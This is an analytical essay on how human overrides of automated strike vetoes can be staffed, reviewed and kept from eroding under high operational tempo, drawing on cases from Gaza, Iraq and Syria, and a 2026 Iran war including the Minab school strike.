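No one has published a measurement of k for strike cells, or of how logging affects override rates there. Logging alone seems to deter very few people, since hospital staff in Norway and Australia kept overriding freely when nobody followed up. Some deterrence is desirable, because doctors often wrongly override correct alerts. But fear of review discourages the officer with the director's phone call as well as the officer with a hunch.

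Reviewing some of the vetoes that officers obeyed would help to even this out, because an officer who let a mistaken veto stand might then have to explain himself too. Separating learning from punishment would also help. After a crash, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation and keeps its confidential witness statements out of disciplinary proceedings, while a separate inquiry handles legal questions. A force could likewise promise not to discipline an officer who had the authority to override, followed the procedure and gave an honest reason, even if he turned out to be wrong. It could still punish false entries and skipped approvals, and it couldn't extend the promise to war crimes.

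Officers will judge such a promise by what happens to the first few people who rely on it. A force can check whether they believe it by tracking how often they lift vetoes that reviewers later find mistaken. If officers lifted half of these vetoes before the reviews began and a tenth afterwards, the reviews are preventing more lawful strikes than anyone intended, and the force should change how it runs them.

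## What happens to override rules when the pace of strikes rises?

A brigade with eight overrides a week can have a lawyer read every one. A force that strikes a thousand targets a day may get fifty override requests a day, and the people who answer them can't read any faster. When operational tempo, the rate at which a force plans and carries out strikes, exceeds what its staff can approve and review, the force must either delay strikes or relax its rules. In the recent wars with detailed public accounts, forces mostly relaxed the rules.

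### Fifty requests a day

Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets a day, the automated check vetoes 5 per cent of them, and officers ask for an override every time. If each of the 50 requests takes 30 minutes to review, one desk staffed around the clock can handle only 48 a day, so the backlog grows by two requests a day. After ten days, a new request would wait about ten hours. Two desks could keep up and would be busy about half the time.

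Half-busy desks sound generous, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. A standard queueing formula gives the wait if they arrive at random and review times vary widely around 30 minutes. Let a be the average number of busy desks, here 25/24, or 1.04. Then:

chance that both desks are busy = X / (1 + a + X), where X = a² / (2 − a)

average wait = that chance × 30 minutes / (2 − a)

The chance is 36 per cent, and the average wait is 11 minutes. The officer watching the launcher has only 12 minutes for both the wait and the review, so urgent requests need a separate, quicker line. A third desk cuts the average wait to under two minutes.

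| Targets a day | Share vetoed | Requests | Desk-hours needed | Desks | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 5% | 17 | 8.5 | 1 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 25 | 1 | 104% (falls behind) |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 25 | 2 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 3 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 100 | 5 | 83% |

If a second approver must also spend 30 minutes on every override, the 50 requests take 50 desk-hours and two desks fall behind, just as one did before.

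An overloaded desk can also hide the problem by shortening its reviews. One desk can answer 50 requests a day if it cuts the average review from 30 minutes to just under 29, and 200 if it cuts the average to about seven. It can do this without a rule change and without telling the commander.

### Six ways the rules weaken

Shorter reviews leave the written procedure alone. Other changes alter who decides, or which strikes need a decision at all.

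| Change | In the launcher case | What the override log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Authority moves to a lower echelon | The brigade may lift a veto that used to go to the division | More overrides, all within the rules |
| Thresholds rise | The check ignores the clinic unless it predicts more than 20 deaths | Fewer vetoes and fewer overrides |
| Emergency exceptions become routine | The officer calls the strike self-defence because the launcher might fire at somebody | "Self-defence" beside most entries |
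| Standing approvals replace single decisions | A morning order clears every launcher in the district | One approval and many strikes |
| People share second keys | The second approver reads his code out to the officer | Two approvals a few seconds apart |
| Reviews fall behind | A lawyer opens the file four months later | Entries with no verdict |

A higher threshold is the hardest change to spot, because it makes the log look better. It can also change who may approve an override, even if the wording of the override rule stays the same. If the rank needed for an override depends on expected deaths, and a brigade's limit rises from 2 to 20, then authority to override a veto on a strike likely to kill 12 people in a clinic moves from the theatre commander to the brigade.

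There is little public evidence from recent wars on whether the second person approving an override fails to check it independently. The best reason to expect such failures comes from a children's hospital, where nurses checked together nearly every time but independently only 1 per cent of the time.

### Where "a thousand strikes a day" comes from

The often-cited figure of a thousand strikes a day in the 2026 Iran war mixes several counts. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Airwars used American and Israeli statements to make a conservative estimate of 1,000 targets a day for the two forces combined in the first days.

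The estimate of a continuing daily rate seems to come from Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and from CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, published on 18 March 2026. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* quotes Montgomery as saying that the military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them, so the number of strikes was lower. Lyngaas reports a similar figure from Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, but Kurilla was describing a system that let the command strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours "with the capacity to do even more".

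In April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day, about a third of the American forces' opening rate of a thousand. On the assumptions above, one desk could handle 340 targets a day. But a force that staffed for the average would be short of people on the first day, when the list is longest and the data have been tested least.

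War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision if one person makes them all. Twenty commanders working separately would have nearly half an hour for each strike, but they would probably share lawyers and imagery analysts, who would run short of time first.

### Israel after 7 October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, the Israeli military's leadership gave mid-ranking officers new powers to approve strikes. The New York Times described the order in December 2024, based on military documents and interviews with soldiers and officials. Officers could attack low-ranking fighters and thousands of sites that had not been priorities in earlier Gaza wars, and could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In the earlier wars, according to the newspaper, the limit was sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The order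 made three of the changes in the table by moving authority down, raising the threshold for civilian harm and approving whole categories of target in advance.

An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this a cap, while Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, said officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later. The newspaper reported that the army tightened its rules from November 2023, though they remained looser than before the war.

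The army acknowledged that its rules had changed. It said that its forces had kept to the law throughout, and that Hamas's attack, tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians made the war hard to compare with others. A limit of 20 can be lawful for some targets, but the army's reply does not show whether mid-ranking officers could judge each case properly at that speed.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli outlets, on software that helped choose targets. Unnamed military sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man.

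+972 also reported in April 2024 that the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found that the software was right about 90 per cent of the time. If so, the army relied on a sample check instead of making thousands of individual decisions. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice broke the duty to take precautions, but that conclusion is no more reliable than the anonymous accounts behind it.

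### Iraq and Syria, 2016 and 2017

The United States moved authority over strikes to lower levels of command in steps during its campaign against Islamic State. USA Today reported in April 2016 that, since the previous autumn, the Pentagon had let the general running the campaign approve more strikes that risked civilian deaths, up to ten in some areas, without referring them to Central Command, the higher headquarters that had previously made those decisions. The Associated Press reported in early 2017 that the general's successor, Stephen Townsend, had in December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, let American advisers alongside Iraqi units call in strikes without first going through a headquarters strike cell.

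In May 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said that President Trump had delegated authority to the right level so that forces could move faster, but that the rules of engagement had not changed. Both statements can be true, because the same rules can produce different decisions when a more junior officer applies them with less staff. In September of that year, Townsend argued in Foreign Policy that reports of civilian deaths in the campaign were vastly inflated.

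It is hard to tell how many deaths the delegation caused. A strike in western Mosul in March 2017 killed at least 105 civilians. The military's inquiry found that a bomb aimed at two snipers had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building. Nobody who approved the strike knew about the explosives, and a general further up the chain of command might not have known either.

Talon Anvil is clearer evidence of an exception becoming routine. This secret American strike cell picked targets in the war against Islamic State from 2014 to 2019. The New York Times reported in December 2021 that its operators often avoided the slower checks on ordinary strikes by describing strikes as self-defence, even when the targets were far from any fighting. A month earlier the newspaper had reported an Air Force officer's estimate that by late 2018 the wider task force claimed self-defence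 for about 80 per cent of its strikes.

That percentage is one officer's figure, and the military defended the practice in at least one important case. A review ordered after the reporting examined a 2019 strike near Baghuz, Syria, which the task force had called self-defence. The review found no breach of the rules of engagement or the law of war, but criticised how the command had reported and investigated civilian deaths.

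Troops under attack need a self-defence exception to machine vetoes, but officers could stretch it in the same way. If they claimed it for 80 per cent of 50 vetoes a day, 40 strikes would skip the second approver, and staff at the two desks would have ample time for the other ten. A workable exception should therefore require the officer to name the unit under fire and its position, and that unit to confirm by radio.

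### The alerts before the Minab strike

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, which is lower than the toll Iranian state media gave. The Pentagon has not released its report, so public knowledge of the approvals comes mainly from unnamed officials.

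In July CNN reported that the targeting databases had contained automatic warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed checking. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources also said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

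This is the closest public case to a human overriding a machine veto, but accounts of it leave unclear whether every target needed a senior officer's approval or only those the software flagged. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) describes a system in which a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If that applied to all targets, the alert was only a warning, and commanders could ignore it and approve the target as they would any other. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of the same CNN report, ties the senior officer's approval to the warnings themselves. On that reading, the software held back an outdated target until a senior officer released it. That is close to a soft veto, with the override held by the commanders who released the target.

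Senior officers gave the approvals, as a rule that matches rank to risk would have required, but this did not help because they were the ones in a hurry. They also seem to have approved lists, so one decision may have cleared many alerts at once.

The alert may also have been nearly useless as a signal. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, because analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. If 1,000 targets carried the alert and five of those records were dangerously wrong, a commander who overrode every alert would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Even so, overriding them all would be the better choice only if hitting a wrong target were less than 199 times as bad as postponing a strike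 on a sound one, and postponing a strike on a building usually does little harm.

Requiring analysts to look at a recent image of each target would have worked better than either obeying or ignoring the alerts. At ten minutes a target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings at the Minab site. Ten minutes might have been enough for that site, though not for every building.

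Officials told the Los Angeles Times that other checks were also missing. Some staff expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag stale information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so they could lapse without anyone deciding to override them. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

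*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, citing more than a dozen current and former national security staff, that the Trump administration had lowered the level at which officials may authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. These changes were general, and there is no public evidence that they affected who approved the Minab strike.

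The review then fell behind. Cohen reports that as of early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence assessment that normally follows a notable strike. Central Command still held the findings that investigators had submitted in April. Only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the assessment, and that the delay came from failures going back years. One source called it "damage control". If that source is right, the delay had little to do with workload, and more lawyers wouldn't have shortened it.

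In March Human Rights Watch wrote in *Iran* (2026) that nobody had put forward evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The Pentagon declined to comment on that finding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

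### What carries over to machine vetoes

None of these forces is known to have used a machine veto, so the cases are indirect evidence. A soft veto would still rely on the same kinds of rules that were loosened in these cases, including limits on expected deaths, the rank needed for approval, a self-defence exception and a later review. The same commanders would set these rules under the same pressure, so they would probably loosen the override rules too.

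A veto might have one advantage over a customary review. A headquarters can skip a customary review, as happened before Minab, without having to make a decision or leave a record. A veto stops the strike until somebody acts, and the log records who did. This advantage disappears if one signature can release a whole list of targets, so each override should cover only one.

A veto could also make things worse. Commanders who trust it may cut the human reviews around it, much as some staff at Central Command seem to have expected Maven to catch old data. If the force then raises the threshold for blocking a strike, it loses the veto as well as the reviews.

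### An emergency exception in writing

A force might write a rule like the one in the American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09. The 2023 text lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior officials' review of an autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review.

The exception is worth copying in two respects. Only the holder of one named post, well above the people who want the weapon, can grant it, and one safeguard stays in place in any emergency. An equivalent rule for strikes might let a theatre commander suspend the second approval but never the ban on aiming at a working hospital.

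The clause has no expiry date, though, and does not define "urgent". A waiver also covers a type of weapon, so it can work much like a standing approval for every later strike with that weapon. A 2024 law requires the department to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved, including any that received a waiver, but Congress gets that count only after the event. The current revision of the directive would weaken the rule if it let a lower-ranking official grant the waiver or let the waiver cover the legal review.

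### Countermeasures and how they fail

Staffing is the easiest thing to fix in advance, because a force can calculate how many strikes its override desks can support:

strikes a day = desks × 24 × u / (v × t)

If a desk can be busy 60% of the time without long queues (u = 0.6), the check vetoes 5% of strikes (v = 0.05), and each request takes half an hour (t = 0.5), one desk supports 576 strikes a day and two support 1,152. Two desks need about ten people, as many as Central Command's civilian-harm team had before the cuts. The order for the operation could cap planned strikes at 576 a day until the second desk opens.

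A commander short of people can satisfy this formula by making the check less sensitive, which lowers v. Staffing rules therefore also need a rule that only a higher headquarters may change a threshold, in writing and with reasons. The software could keep running the old limit in the background and report how many strikes it would have blocked. If the old limit would have stopped 60 strikes a day and the new one stops 15, the higher headquarters would know that 45 strikes a day no longer trigger a veto. This protects against units gradually loosening the check on their own. It would have done nothing in Israel in October 2023, when the leadership itself issued the order. In such a case, the remaining checks are courts, legislators and allies outside the chain of command.

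Exceptions should expire, for example after 72 hours, unless somebody senior renews them and gives a new reason. Renewal can become a habit. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. Requiring a different officer to approve each renewal, after reading how the exception has been used, might make renewal less automatic, though officers might also just take turns signing.

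A daily cap on overrides can block a strong request because weaker ones came first. If the limit is ten, the second officer to ask may get an override on a hunch, and the eleventh may be refused even with the director of the clinic on the phone. Officers who fear running out will also hurry to use their share, or will edit the clinic's entry so that they don't need an override. Israel's daily limit on endangered civilians drew the related criticism that a cap can look like a quota, and it lasted only two days. A cap works better if reaching it requires the division to take over the decisions or ask why there were so many overrides.

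An automatic slowdown on overrides can limit delays in legal review. Suppose officers override 25 vetoes a day and lawyers can review 15. After five days, 50 overrides are waiting, which is more than three days' work. If reviews are due within three days, the software could then stop accepting overrides for planned targets until the lawyers catch up. Strikes in self-defence would be exempt, and perhaps also strikes on targets about to escape.

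Armed forces already accept something similar for their own safety. In April 2023, after helicopter crashes had killed 12 soldiers in a month, the US Army grounded its aviators for extra training, except those on critical missions. A slowdown tied to reviews would also give commanders a reason to finish inquiries, because a command that delayed one for months would lose its power to override in the meantime.

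Lawyers could come under pressure to clear files in five minutes each, and an outside office would have to reopen some of them to check. An enemy who learned about the rule could also park more launchers beside clinics to exhaust the quota of reviews. These risks are a reason to slow overrides of planned strikes, where the force can usually choose another target, but not all strikes.

### The objection that delay costs lives

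Commanders reasonably answer that people die while staff deliberate. Soldiers in Mosul were under fire while they waited for a distant headquarters to approve a strike. Lyngaas also describes the general military argument that whoever observes, decides and acts fastest has the advantage. An adversary with fewer scruples won't wait for a second approver.

The objection is right about some targets. Suppose a launcher fires once every two hours and kills an average of one person each time. If it stays put, waiting 11 minutes for a free desk leads to about 0.09 expected deaths. If it drives off during the wait and fires for another day, the expected deaths rise to 12. Nearly all the harm from delay therefore comes from targets that will vanish, and those should get the quick line, the delegated authority and the drone that looks at the clinic in three minutes.

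The argument from time pressure is much weaker when the target is a building. Amoroso and colleagues separate time pressure that comes with the situation, as when a nuclear missile may be minutes away, from pressure that commanders create by asking people to keep up with software. The school in Minab was a fixed site that had been in the database for years. The attackers would have lost little by dropping it from the first day's list, and the legal duty to verify targets also supported dropping it.

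The United States chose the date of its opening strikes on Iran, so it could have finished checking its fixed targets before it started. A planner could reply that the strikes were meant to cripple Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and that a naval base hit on the second day might be empty. That is a fair reason to strike the base on the first day, but at most it justifies speed after the first missile.

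It is also debatable whether a safe force must be slow. War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces have to match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that the same AI that speeds up targeting could improve oversight at the same pace. The Los Angeles Times, citing one unnamed person familiar with the work and no numbers, reports that Maven's new rechecks of intelligence have already caught some anomalies. Amoroso and colleagues point out that somebody must verify an AI's output too, which can use up the time the AI saved. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

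A force could settle part of this argument before its next war by running an exercise at 100, 300 and then 1,000 targets a day, with a known number of bad targets hidden in the list. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 bad targets at the lowest rate and 9 of 20 at the highest, commanders would know roughly how many more bad targets reviewers miss at the faster pace, and could weigh that against the targets they expect to lose by going slower.
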